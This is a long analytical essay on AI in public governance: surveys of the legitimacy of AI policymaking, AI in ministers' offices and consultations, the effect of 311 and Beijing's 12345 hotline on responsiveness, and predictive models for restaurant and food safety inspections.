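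John Danaher's objection applies even to a model that voters have authorised. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that reliance on algorithms can erode both conditions. If the imagined model gives no reasons a person can follow, an opposition party can't point out a mistake in the budget or propose a better budget. Voters could dismiss the model, but they would have little idea when they should.

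Most people don't understand today's budgets either. Few voters read them, and ministers rely on economic models they couldn't rebuild. A democracy can work without every voter following the reasoning, as long as some journalists, auditors and opposition politicians can follow it and tell the rest where it fails. With the imagined model, even they couldn't do this.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) offers a reply on participation. It describes personal AI agents that learn a citizen's preferences and could vote on that citizen's behalf. It also discusses Brazucracia, a system that ranks policy proposals for each user instead of recommending a party. With a personal agent, someone could influence thousands of decisions instead of casting one vote every few years. However, Danaher's worry still applies if people stop checking how their agents vote.

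A fair number of people say they would accept rule by AI. Starke and Lünich cite a 2019 survey in which 25% of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In a survey by Spain's IE University, about 75% of respondents in China wanted AI to replace some politicians, which The Jakarta Post links to a preference for results over process. People who give such answers may be expressing a low opinion of politicians as much as a high opinion of AI.

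### Who should set the EU budget

Starke and Lünich tested how people judge an AI that makes policy. In April 2019 they gave 572 members of a German online panel one of three short texts about the EU's annual budget. The first described the current procedure, in which the European Commission drafts the budget and the member governments and the European Parliament negotiate over it. In the second, an AI at the EU's audit office calculates the best distribution within a few hours, then auditors check it and two commissioners sign it. In the third, the AI writes the draft and the politicians then debate and change it. All participants saw the same pie chart of spending.

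| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Politicians | AI drafts, politicians decide | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens could take part and have influence (input) | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| The process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate (throughput) | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 |
| The process would achieve the EU's goals (output) | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 |
| Accept and agree with the decision (output) | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 |

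Respondents rated the AI acting alone below the politicians on all four measures. The most informative result is in the last row, where they were less willing to accept an identical budget when an AI had chosen it. Their view of the budget therefore depended partly on who chose it.

The mixed version scored almost as well as the politicians. The only clear difference was on input, where it scored about a quarter of a point lower, even though the elected Parliament debated the budget in both versions and the AI replaced only the Commission's draft. People may have felt that whoever writes the draft has real power, or they may have reacted to the mention of AI. Input scores were very low throughout, even for the politicians.

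This did not test the argument from good results, because respondents read a promise of "optimal" results with no account of what the AI would optimise and no evidence that it forecast well. A respondent could reasonably reject it for that reason alone. The panel was also better educated than the population and answered more than three years before ChatGPT came out.

Evidence that AI performs well might not change many minds. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, based on a German survey experiment, concludes that presenting the benefits of AI as objective facts has limited power to persuade if it ignores what the government uses the AI for.

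### Newer evidence on policy choices

Most experiments on government AI concern decisions about one person, such as whether to approve a benefit claim. A policy choice affects everyone and involves setting priorities, so people may judge it differently.

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, studied decisions about where to put wind turbines in Germany. In the summer of 2022, they surveyed 1,205 people selected to match the population by age, gender and education. Some read that a council of citizens proposes sites, and others read that an AI proposes them using technical data and information on local people's acceptance of wind power. In both versions, a regional authority made the final decision. The citizens' council scored slightly higher on input legitimacy, and the researchers detected no difference in throughput or output legitimacy. Half the respondents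 also read a minister's statement presenting energy as a matter of national security, but this did not detectably change how they compared the two procedures.

This result is less favorable to AI than it first seems. A citizens' council is a demanding standard of participation, but respondents didn't see the two procedures as very different. On a five-point scale, they rated the role of technology at about 3.6 with the AI and 3.2 with the council. In the EU experiment, the corresponding ratings were 4.2 for the mixed version and 2.1 for politicians alone. A weak contrast tends to produce small effects. The two procedures also differed in how citizens took part, so the researchers do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI.

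Surveys about parliaments show more resistance. In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked people in Britain and Japan how much they supported AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and "AI or robots" that decide for them (*Democracy by algorithm*, 2025). On a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5, average support for AI helping was 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan, while average support for AI deciding was 1.40 and 2.21. Nearly four in five British respondents gave AI deciding the lowest possible score, and almost half gave AI helping the same score.

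Their results also illustrate the difference between trust and legitimacy. Britons who trusted the government more were somewhat more willing to let members of parliament use AI, but no more willing to let AI replace them. Trusting politicians gives people some reason to let them choose their own tools, but no reason to support replacing them. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both uses of AI.

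In other surveys, the public seems much keener on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked what kind of assistance people wanted with community decisions. For spending local taxes, 47.8% chose AI and 28.0% chose humans, and AI also led for local services, everyday administration and rules for online content. These results conflict with the British figures less than they seem to, because people can want AI's help with a budget and still want a council to set it. The organisation itself distinguishes AI that serves as a tool from AI that replaces human decisions. The word "robots" in the British and Japanese question probably also lowered support.

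People generally want AI to advise. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reports three British studies, found that respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or experts. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites a 2024 study in which over 60% of respondents would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight and politicians 75%. It is hard to know what respondents pictured, because an AI could have a quarter of the votes on a committee, but a minister who reads its advice either follows it or doesn't.

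### Decisions about individuals

People also tend to prefer humans for individual cases, but other things can matter more. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao and Wright, 2022) used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents repeatedly choose between two profiles whose features vary at random. In October 2020, 970 American adults each chose three times between reviewers for their welfare applications. The reviewers were officials or algorithms with different amounts of training, and the officials also varied in race and gender.

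Being an official raised a reviewer's chance of being chosen by about 10 percentage points, while having five or six years of training instead of less than one raised it by about 30. Many respondents therefore seem to have cared more about the reviewer's competence than about whether it was human. They expected algorithms to be more efficient than officials but worse at applying equity, meaning fair treatment that considers people's circumstances.

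The preference for humans also depended on the official's race, as Black respondents preferred Black officials to the algorithm but had no clear preference between the algorithm and officials of other races. People who expect an official to be prejudiced may not mind an impersonal algorithm deciding instead. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens' Expectations* reports Norwegian experiments in which people sometimes wanted officials to be more like themselves in background when those officials used AI, and tended to care less about the officials' technical expertise.

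Such comparisons also depend on what respondents have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Thinking about AI in recruitment made people more critical of human recruiters, while thinking first about discrimination by human recruiters made people less worried about discrimination by AI. An experiment that presents an official and an algorithm side by side may therefore find a smaller gap than one that shows each respondent only one of them.

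Support for AI also depends on the task. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports that people in Britain and Japan were fairly open to AI handling routine administration, but less so when decisions were complex or required discretion.

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues asked about 4,200 Americans in late 2021 to imagine a police agency adopting an AI tool. They randomly varied whether the agency was the local sheriff's office or the FBI, and whether the tool predicted where crime would happen or looked for misconduct by officers. Some respondents also read that the agency lacked the money and expertise to use the tool fully.

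People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Support for the plan itself was nearly the same, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, and the difference could be due to chance. People can therefore trust one agency more than another without supporting its use of AI much more. Republicans accounted for much of the gap in trust, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. The researchers found no overall difference between predicting crime and detecting misconduct.

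The admission that the agency lacked expertise had no detectable effect on perceived legitimacy. This suggests that perceived legitimacy is a poor guide to normative legitimacy, since an agency that can't run a tool properly has a much weaker case for using it on people.

Some of these studies measure fairness or acceptance, others measure trust, and *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) measures people's sense of losing control over decisions separately from their trust in government. An effect on one of these measures may not appear in the others.

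### AI in ministers' offices

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in an interview that he often used chatbots such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. They hadn't voted for his human advisers either, and as long as Kristersson makes up his own mind, his right to decide still comes from the parliament that chose him. The objection is stronger when applied to throughput, the process by which decisions are made. A parliamentary committee can question an adviser about what the prime minister heard and why, but it can't question a chatbot in the same way. And if many ministers ask the same few chatbots, one model's bias could affect many decisions that look independent.

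*Is it ok for politicians to use AI* reports that Tom Tugendhat, a British Conservative MP, criticised colleagues for drafting speeches with ChatGPT and warned them not to outsource their judgement. A speech is part of how a representative gives reasons for a vote, even though it does not itself change anyone's benefits. Constituents might reasonably mind if those reasons came from software and the representative had never thought them through.

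Albania went further, at least in its language, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025 and said it would make public procurement free of corruption. Rama was arguing purely from the good results he expected. An AI system doesn't take bribes, which is an advantage over some human ministers. But people still have to decide what counts as the best bid, and those people can still be corrupt.

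### AI in public consultations

In a public consultation, a government asks people to comment on a plan before it decides. The consultation adds to input legitimacy only if officials take the comments into account, which is difficult with thousands of long replies. In May 2025 the British government reported that it had used Consult, an AI tool built by its own staff, on a live consultation for the first time. The Scottish Government had asked how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and more than 2,000 people replied. Consult sorted the replies into themes and officials checked its work. The results were nearly identical to those from officials sorting the replies themselves.

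Matching the officials is a sensible test of accuracy, but a consultation is meant to do more than count opinions. Suppose 500 people write that a rule is too strict, and one nurse points out that it would accidentally ban a treatment for burns. The nurse's reply may be the most useful, and a count of themes could easily hide it. A better test of legitimacy would check whether unusual replies like this reach the person who decides. AI also makes it easy to write replies in bulk. In their study of parliaments, Pickering and colleagues note the risk that fabricated messages will overwhelm legislators and make real public input harder to believe.

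### An experiment with people on the losing side

Fulay and colleagues built a system intended to win losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision. An AI interviews each participant for 45 minutes about their life and views on work. A language model then predicts how strongly each person supports a proposal, and a chart places everyone from low to high support. Users can click on other people to read extracts from their interviews and hear them in their own voices.

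The researchers tested it on 181 online workers in the United States, who voted on proposals such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. They randomly assigned whether each participant gave an interview and whether they saw the display. Every participant then saw the decision go against their stated preference.

Seeing the display raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but the evidence for this was weaker. People who saw the display hardly changed their views on the policies, so the effect on trust does not seem to come from persuasion. Giving an interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on their trust.

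The display had a much smaller effect on trust among people who had given an interview, at about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that these people felt more invested and so took defeat harder. If that is right, a government that invites people to contribute at length may disappoint them more when it decides against them. The finding is tentative because only 42 people had both the interview and the display.

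The comparison also favors the display. People who didn't see it learned little more than that they had lost, and almost any explanation might have looked good next to that. The study can't show whether the voices, the life stories or the chart produced the effect.

A larger concern is that the votes didn't determine the result. The researchers wanted every participant to lose, so they chose which profiles each one saw. Someone who supported the higher minimum wage, for example, saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. This was a reasonable way to study people on the losing side, but perceived legitimacy rose for a decision whose outcome was fixed in advance. One participant rightly suspected that the percentages weren't real, but came to believe in the display after hearing their own recording in it.

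## Whether data systems make government answer requests faster

Defending government AI by its results works only if the results are good. Results are easy to check for everyday requests, because anyone can see whether the city has filled a pothole.

Responsiveness is how fully and how quickly a government acts on what people need or ask for. It has at least four measures: how fast the government replies, how many problems it fixes, whether it treats neighbourhoods equally, and whether it changes policy. A government can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a city may text back within a minute of a pothole report but leave the hole there for a year. It may fix most potholes but take longest in the poorest districts. If the same hole opens every spring, residents may want a policy change, such as a bigger maintenance budget, more than another patch.

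In *Next Level Responsiveness*, a Harvard paper that encourages cities to adopt AI, Goldsmith and Swope (2026) regard patching a pothole after a complaint as a mere transaction. They call a city hall responsive if it tracks what residents care about and plans around it. In Sugar Land, Texas, surveys showed that residents were satisfied with every service except public transport, so the city began subsidising an on-demand van service. Satisfaction with public transport then rose by 50%. The investment was $10 million, and Goldsmith and Swope do not say whether the gain was worth it.

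### From a report to a closed ticket

In much of North America, people report non-emergency problems through a service called 311, after its phone number. Baltimore's 311 line became fully active in 1999, to reduce the load on the emergency number, 911. Before Calgary had a 311 line, residents had to choose among more than 500 phone numbers for questions and complaints. New York City's system now receives over 3 million reports a year.

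A resident reports a problem by phone, on a web form or with a photo sent through an app. The system opens a record, usually called a ticket, with the time, the location and a category such as "graffiti" or "street light out". The category determines which department gets the ticket and often how long that department has to respond. The department inspects the problem, sends a crew if one is needed, and closes the ticket. Because the software records the time of each step, the city can see how long requests take and which departments are slow.

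Governments can use AI at several of these steps. It can recognise a pothole in a photo and open the ticket, or choose the category and department. Cameras on city buses can also spot damage before anyone reports it.

The last step, closing the ticket, causes the most trouble for users of the data. A department may close a ticket because it repaired the street light, because an inspector found nothing wrong, or because the light belongs to a private company. The Philadelphia Citizen reported that Nick Jain, a Philadelphia businessman and blogger, analysed about 466,000 of the city's 311 requests from 2024 and 2025 and found that "closed" meant different things in different neighbourhoods. A study that relies on closing dates therefore measures what departments record, which may differ from what residents find in the street.

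### The Calgary experiment

A class at the University of Calgary avoided this problem by checking in person. *Do 311 Service Request Systems Increase Responsiveness?* (Ahmad, Eng and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment that the students and their professor ran in February 2025. Each participant found two problems of the same type in the same neighbourhood, such as two patches of graffiti, and photographed both. A coin flip decided which one the participant reported to 311. The participant returned 3 to 10 days later (4.7 on average) to check whether each problem was still there.

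The final data had 250 observations. Graffiti (87) and snow or ice (68) were the most common problems, followed by debris, broken street lights, road signs and potholes. By the return visit, 37% of the problems were gone, ranging from 14% of the road sign problems to 58% of the debris.

Reporting a problem made it 26 percentage points more likely to be gone (standard error 6), so the true effect is probably between about 14 and 38 points. Combined with the overall rate, this implies that roughly half of the reported problems were gone, compared with about a quarter of the unreported ones. Some unreported problems presumably disappeared because snow melts and crews have regular rounds. Without the coin flip, participants might have reported mainly the worst-looking problems, which a city would probably fix sooner anyway.

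The effect on the city as a whole is less certain. If a crew sent to clean the reported graffiti also cleaned the unreported patch, the effect of a report is larger than 26 points. If the crew would otherwise have cleaned the unreported patch that week, some of the gain came from cleaning one patch instead of the other, which left the city no cleaner overall.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether the effect of reporting varied with social disadvantage across the 42 communities, using the city's index. They found no difference and call this null result precisely estimated, which seems too strong. Their figures are compatible with reporting being up to about 30 points more or less effective in a community scoring 55 on the index than in one scoring 25. With 250 observations, the experiment could detect the overall effect of a report but not a moderate difference in that effect between rich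 and poor areas.

The experiment tested the effect of reporting a problem, not of adding AI. Every report went through the same system, and no comparison group used the 500 old phone numbers. The result shows that Calgary acts on residents' reports, usually within days, but it doesn't show how much faster the city would act if software sorted them.

### Equal treatment of neighbourhoods

*Unequal Responsiveness in City Service Delivery* (Hamel and Holliday, 2024) analysed about 42 million requests made to 13 large US cities between 2011 and 2019. On average, white and affluent neighbourhoods got faster responses than poor and non-white ones, but the gap almost disappeared when comparing requests for the same service.

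Hamel and Holliday compared all requests made in the same city on the same day and found that waits were about 9% longer in the least white group of neighbourhoods than in the whitest. The gap was less than 1% among requests for the same service. They suggest that poorer and less white neighbourhoods tend to ask for things that take more time and resources. Six of the cities also recorded an expected wait for many requests, which was about 24% longer in the least white neighbourhoods, again because of what people asked for.

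This is good evidence that officials don't give requests from poor areas the lowest priority, but it doesn't settle whether the system is fair. If a city hires many people to remove graffiti and few to repair pavements, neighbourhoods with broken pavements will wait longer even though every pavement request gets the same treatment. Residents who have waited two months for a pavement repair may not be reassured to learn that richer people wait as long for the same repair.

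Jain's analysis of Philadelphia found that the median wait in lower-income postcodes was about 54% longer than in higher-income ones. A gap that size deserves an explanation, but the raw comparison can't show whether the city treats poor areas worse or receives different kinds of requests from them.

All these figures leave out problems that nobody reports. The Rappaport Institute's *311 Usage and Civic Engagement in Boston* (2026) examines why some residents use the service less than others, and warns that bad service can convince people that the city doesn't care about them. If those people stop calling, their streets will look well maintained in the data.

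Reporting can also reduce inequality. Hurricane Michael cut the power to nearly every household in Tallahassee in 2018. In *Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide*, Xu and Tang (2020) combined reports to the city's 311 platform with electricity meter data and found that racial minorities were more likely than other residents to report the outage. The city gave priority to areas with more requests, and minority households that reported got their power back faster, which narrowed the gap with other households. The same rule would have widened the gap if minority households had reported less. People have an unusually strong reason to report a blackout, so this case is weak evidence about who reports routine problems such as cracked pavement.

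### Platforms that governments ignore

Calgary and the 13 American cities had departments ready to act on reports, which many reporting systems lack. In *When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?*, Peixoto and Fox (2016) reviewed 23 digital platforms, mostly in developing countries, through which people could complain, report problems or campaign. Where the data allowed, they rated a platform's results as high if the government acted on at least half of submissions, medium for 20–50%, and low for less. Seven platforms rated high and four medium. The other twelve had low results or none.

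Some of the failed platforms were popular. U-Report in Uganda, which polls young people by text message, had more than 299,000 registered users, but an evaluation found no systematic evidence that it affected policy or the behaviour of members of parliament. Huduma, a Kenyan platform, passed on 3,000 reports, but none led to a solution.

In all seven successful cases, the government ran the platform or was a partner in it. Kenya's MajiVoice, for instance, attaches complaints about water supply to the utility's work orders, so managers can see whether anyone has dealt with them. Response times fell by half. Most complaints still arrived in person, which suggests that the utility's internal tracking mattered more than the app.

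Peixoto and Fox conclude that such platforms mostly increase officials' capacity to respond and have seldom changed their willingness. For example, a map of leaks helps a water manager only if the manager wants to repair the pipes. Government partnership isn't enough either, since two of the platforms with government partners still had low results.

The evidence dates from about 2015, before the current generation of AI, and some of it comes from the platforms' own websites. Rio de Janeiro's service reported that it had solved 99% of complaints, while 74% of users were satisfied. If it had really solved 99% of complaints, more users might have been satisfied, although the two figures measure different things.

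### Beijing's 12345 hotline

Beijing is an example of what can happen when political leaders compel officials to respond to requests. In 2019 the city launched a reform called Jiesu Jiban, or Swift Response to Public Complaints, based on its 12345 phone line. The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) says that the reform also covers enquiries, requests for help, reports of misconduct and suggestions, and that the city evaluates performance by rates of response, resolution and satisfaction.

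In *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system*, Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer follow one complaint through the system, changing names and dates but keeping the real intervals between steps. At 10:02 one morning, a man phoned to report rubbish dumped outside a factory. An operator recorded the call and chose a category from a scheme with 2,245 at its most detailed level. By 10:07 the case had passed through the district to the responsible town, which confirmed receipt at 10:11. Local staff inspected the site the next day. Village representatives then cleared the rubbish and phoned the man to tell him. Afterwards, another operator called him and asked, from a script, whether the department had contacted him, whether it had solved the problem and whether he was satisfied.

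The deadlines depend on urgency. For the most serious incidents, officials have two hours to go to the site, resolve the problem and report back. They have 24 hours for failures of water, electricity, gas or heating, and seven days for most other requests. Cases that involve several departments can take 15 days, or 30 if they are especially complex.

AI mainly helps with sorting and routing. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) describes a resident who used the hotline's app in June 2019 to report illegal construction in a narrow alley. The software picked out keywords and identified the report as a case for several agencies. Within minutes it had sent the case to the local street office, which had to coordinate the response, and to the district's urban management and planning bureaus. If one of them was late, the delay counted against all three. Li and colleagues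 argue that before the reform, each office would probably have said the building was another's responsibility until the builders had finished it.

Officials' careers depend on the three rates. Each month the city's party secretary names the ten best and ten worst of 343 streets and towns, whose scores often differ by only a few decimal points. One street leader had to explain a low ranking in six interviews with district officials in one week. The city can also change what it rewards. For requests about COVID-19, it raised the weight of a timely response from 20% to 40% of the evaluation and counted satisfaction for only 20%.

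Official figures show large improvements. A city official said the resolution rate rose from 53% to 97% and the satisfaction rate from 65% to 97.3% in about six years (Online News Center of Beijing Forum on SRPC, *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance*, 2024). CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, has since reported city figures of 97.3% for resolution and 97.7% for satisfaction, and about 25 million requests in 2025. Li and colleagues report that the average time to resolve a complaint fell from over 20 days to fewer than 5.

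The reported resolution rates are slightly inconsistent. Li and colleagues put the rate at 97% by the end of 2022, but the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025) gives 96.7% for 2024 and calls it an improvement. The rate may have dipped in between, or the two numbers may cover different periods or kinds of request. The discrepancy is tiny compared with the 44-point rise, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to check what the rate includes.

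Beijing also uses the hotline to find problems that need more than a repair. Since 2021, it has chosen a set of frequent complaints each year for special attention, and one of the first was missing or broken street lamps. In 2024, it reported completing 372 tasks and introducing 104 policies this way. The number of policies is a crude measure of policy change, because some matter much more than others. The hotline is also a limited way to challenge policy, because officials class some demands as "unreasonable requests", including objections to school admissions decisions and to the demolition of illegal buildings. Beijing therefore seems more responsive to requests to carry out its policies well than to requests to change them.

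### Technology or political pressure

Li and colleagues argue that political pressure drove the improvement and that technology made the pressure effective. They used process tracing, a method that reconstructs how an outcome came about by checking each step against interviews, documents and observation. Their material included 42 interviews and more than 60 hours in call centres, street offices and district meetings.

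In their account, local officials before 2019 had good reason to avoid unclear cases, because anyone who took one on might be blamed and leaders could not tell who had done nothing. The party then made handling complaints a test of political loyalty. One bureau chief described being on the city's "shame roll" for low satisfaction as a "political failure". The software let leaders see each office's record in real time, which inspectors could not have done for millions of complaints.

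At a district meeting in 2021, a street office director put the live dashboard on the main screen and told a bureau chief, in front of the district's leaders, that the bureau's missing inspection report was lowering the street office's scores. The director's leverage came from shared records, which a dashboard can display without AI, and from the bureau chief's fear of the rankings.

Departments seem able to dispute the routing software's assignments, although Li and colleagues describe this as impossible. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues report that either the software or a member of staff assigns a case, and that departments negotiate with district command centres to have cases sent elsewhere. The city keeps refining its categories to reduce these disputes. Departments have long passed complaints to one another, and AI may have shortened this process without ending it.

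This evidence doesn't show how much of the rise from 53% to 97% was due to technology, because Beijing introduced deadlines, rankings, shared responsibility and new software in one reform, and Li and colleagues compare the city before and after it. A better test would introduce the software in some districts first while applying the same rankings everywhere. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the technology without the political discipline would produce "sophisticated gaming and superficial compliance", which fits Peixoto and Fox's finding that platforms rarely create willingness to respond.

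Both research teams also have ties to the city. Li and colleagues work at Renmin University in Beijing and describe themselves as insiders whom officials invited to study the reform, and the city's website hosts their article. Li Wenzhao, a Renmin scholar who is evidently the lead author, praised the reform at the city's 2024 forum on it. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues are only partly independent. Two work at universities in Berlin and Amsterdam, but the third is at the Central Party School and conducted the interviews for a project that the city commissioned. These ties are a reason for caution about the successes that the teams report, but they make the reported problems more believable, since neither team had much to gain by inventing them.

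### A higher rate with no more repairs

Suppose a town office receives 100 complaints and fixes 60, for a resolution rate of 60%. The office then reclassifies 30 of the 40 unfixed complaints as unreasonable and leaves them out of the calculation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints that count | 100 | 70 |
| Problems fixed | 60 | 60 |
| Unfixed problems that count | 40 | 10 |
| Resolution rate | 60% | 86% |

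The rate rises by 26 points even though the office has made no more repairs. Some complaints are unreasonable, and a city shouldn't have to count a drunk caller's complaint as a failure. But whoever decides which complaints are unreasonable can change the rate even if the office repairs nothing more.

Beijing could easily classify failures as unreasonable requests, especially because that category can include cases that officials consider resolved and the caller doesn't. This doesn't prove that the city leaves them out of its resolution rate. Local officials complain that they have to investigate and write reports on such requests even when they think them baseless. Reclassification is also unlikely to explain the whole improvement. To raise the rate from 53% to 97% without resolving more complaints, the city would have to discard about 45 of every 100, or nearly all the unresolved ones.

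The evidence of other kinds of gaming is more direct. An official told Li and colleagues that some offices make a quick fix, get the resident to click "satisfied" and close the case within seven days without addressing the underlying cause. Local officials normally receive the caller's surname and phone number, so they can try to sway the caller instead of solving the problem. Residents have also learned to word complaints so that the software treats them as urgent.

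*Mechanical Responsiveness*, a study of China's online petition system, found that officials under heavy pressure from their superiors often respond only for show. The study used interviews from 2022–2024 and quantitative analysis. Petitions are separate from Beijing's hotline and tend to involve harder disputes than rubbish collection, so the finding supports the worry about the hotline but doesn't confirm it.

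In Pakistan, the government of Punjab phoned and texted people who had used public services to ask about quality and corruption. Peixoto and Fox report that officials systematically entered fake or incorrect phone numbers for some of these people, which would keep them from reporting bad officials when the government followed up.

A city could make its statistics harder to manipulate by publishing how many requests it reclassified and how often people complained again about problems it had marked as solved. It could also send independent inspectors to a random sample of closed cases, much as the Calgary students went back to look at the graffiti. Inspections would be less useful for disputes over school places than for broken street lamps, but much of what people report to city hotlines can be seen from the street.

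Pressure for speed has other harmful effects. Officials in Beijing described burnout and working every weekend for months. In late 2022, lockdowns and shortages of medical care flooded the hotline with calls. Street offices couldn't solve these problems however hard their superiors pushed, and one official said the three rates became meaningless.

### What AI adds to response times

None of these studies isolates the effect of AI. A city could do so by randomly sending half its requests through AI routing and half through human operators, with the same crews and deadlines for both, and comparing how long the repairs took. Goldsmith and Swope describe many cities that use AI, but they don't compare examples such as Sugar Land with a similar city that did not use it.

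Hospitals have studied a similar problem. Some radiology departments use AI to flag urgent scans so that doctors read them first, but studies have had inconsistent results on whether this saves time. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) uses a mathematical model of the queue to explain why. Small changes in workflow factors, such as how often scans arrive and how quickly doctors read them, can reverse the conclusion. The model's predictions matched the time savings researchers observed in practice.

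City requests form queues too. In a hypothetical 20-day street repair, staff take one day to read and route the report, the inspection takes three days, and the job waits 16 days for a crew. AI that routes reports instantly would save at most one day. If the crews are already fully booked, it may save nothing, because the job would just wait a day longer for a crew. Moving dangerous potholes to the front of the queue would be valuable, but with the same number of crews, other repairs would take longer.

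AI could save much more time where misrouting causes the delays. If one report in five goes to the wrong department and loses 30 days there, misrouting adds six days to the average wait, and software that prevented half of those mistakes would save three days. Beijing before 2019 seems to have been an extreme case. One pothole there remained for nearly two months while three agencies disputed whose job it was. Calgary probably had less to gain from better routing in 2025, when about half of reported problems were gone within days.

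## Whether predictive models improve inspections, policing and welfare checks

Residents can only report problems they notice, so agencies have to look for others, such as unsafe restaurant kitchens and wrong benefit claims. Because agencies rarely have enough staff to check everything, they have to decide where to look. Supporters of predictive models claim that checking the cases with the highest risk scores first lets an agency act earlier and better with the same staff.

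Predictive models improve inspections, policing and welfare checks only if the predictions are accurate, officials follow them, and following them changes what happens to people. The mistakes also have to fall fairly on different groups. A programme can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, even a very accurate model is useless if inspectors ignore it.

### Whether the predictions are accurate

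Chicago's health department inspects over 15,000 food businesses, most of them twice a year. In 2015 it began using a model to help decide the order of routine inspections, but not their frequency. The model was a logistic regression trained on 17,075 past inspections. Of those, 14.1% had found a critical violation, meaning an immediate health hazard such as food kept at the wrong temperature.

The city tested the model on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014. When analysts reordered the inspections by risk score, restaurants with critical violations came up an average of 7.4 days earlier. The first half of the new schedule contained 69% of those restaurants, compared with an average of 50% for a random order.

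The city also published its code and data, and Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) used them to check its work in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*. They found that the strongest predictor was which inspector had visited last. The city had sorted its inspectors into six colour-coded groups. "Purple" inspectors had found critical violations on 41% of their visits and "brown" ones on 2%. In the model, a last visit from a purple inspector instead of a brown one multiplied the odds of a violation by about 17, while a critical violation at the last inspection multiplied them by only 1.5.

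Purple inspectors may have worked in riskier places, or they may have been stricter. If they were stricter, the score partly measured the inspector's strictness, and a restaurant with a clean record could move up the list because of who had last checked it. Kannan and colleagues recommended dropping the inspector variable. In the test data, 43 of the 99 restaurants last visited by a purple inspector got a critical citation, so the model was good at predicting citations. But citations may not be a good measure of how dirty kitchens are if strict inspectors kept returning to the same restaurants.

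The gain of 7.4 days also comes from a simulation, which assumed that inspectors would have found the same violations on a different day. That is doubtful for food temperature violations, which were more common in summer. Kannan and colleagues compared actual inspections from before and after 2015. They reasoned that if the model caught problems earlier, inspectors answering complaints should find fewer of them. Violation rates rose in both routine and complaint inspections. Department staff said changes they had made after feedback from the state could explain the rise. Because no group of restaurants stayed on the old schedule, the researchers could not tell whether the model had helped.

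A recent Chinese trial had a comparison group. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on over 11 million food test records to predict which cities will be high-risk the following month. On data from 2022, 74% of its high-risk warnings were right, but the reported accuracy scores imply that it caught only about 54% of the high-risk cases.

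In October 2024, officials in Hangzhou made one food sampling plan by judgement and another using the model's scores. The same team tested 100 batches under each plan and found 11 failing batches with the AI-guided plan and 9 with the manual one. A gap of two batches would often occur by chance, although Wang and colleagues present it as an improvement. Reliably detecting a true difference between 9% and 11% would take about 3,500 batches per plan.

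The AI-guided plan sent no inspectors to fresh food shops, because the model rated them very low-risk, while the manual plan gave them 23 of its 100 batches. Skipping these shops may have been efficient for a month, but if officials did it every month, they would collect no new data on them and wouldn't notice if the model's ratings became wrong.

### Whether officials follow them

Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, studied a large American city that let its restaurant inspectors override a ranking. In early 2016, the inspectors listed the restaurants they intended to visit. The city added restaurants from two rankings and shuffled the names together. One ranking used each restaurant's average number of past violations, and the other came from a machine-learning model that also used reviews and other data from Yelp. The city told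 inspectors that its data team had supplied the extra names, but didn't mention an algorithm.

The algorithms were better than the inspectors at finding violations. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 severity-weighted violation points, and those picked by either algorithm averaged about 5 points more. The algorithm that used a simple average did about as well as the machine-learning model, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

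Inspectors mostly kept to their own choices. They visited 58% of the restaurants that they alone had ranked highly, but fewer than 30% of those that came only from an algorithm. Glaeser and colleagues found little evidence that inspectors did better on overdue inspections or serious violations. Saving travel time could also have justified their choices, and inspectors said afterwards that the list ignored distance, but an unvisited restaurant from the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one an inspector went to next.

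The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* by Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, is a little less critical of the inspectors. It concludes that they departed from the recommendations partly because of the department's other goals, but that doing so did not substantially advance those goals overall.

The study's main weakness is that inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and nobody knows how clean the others were. Past violations may also reflect how strict the inspectors were, as in Chicago.

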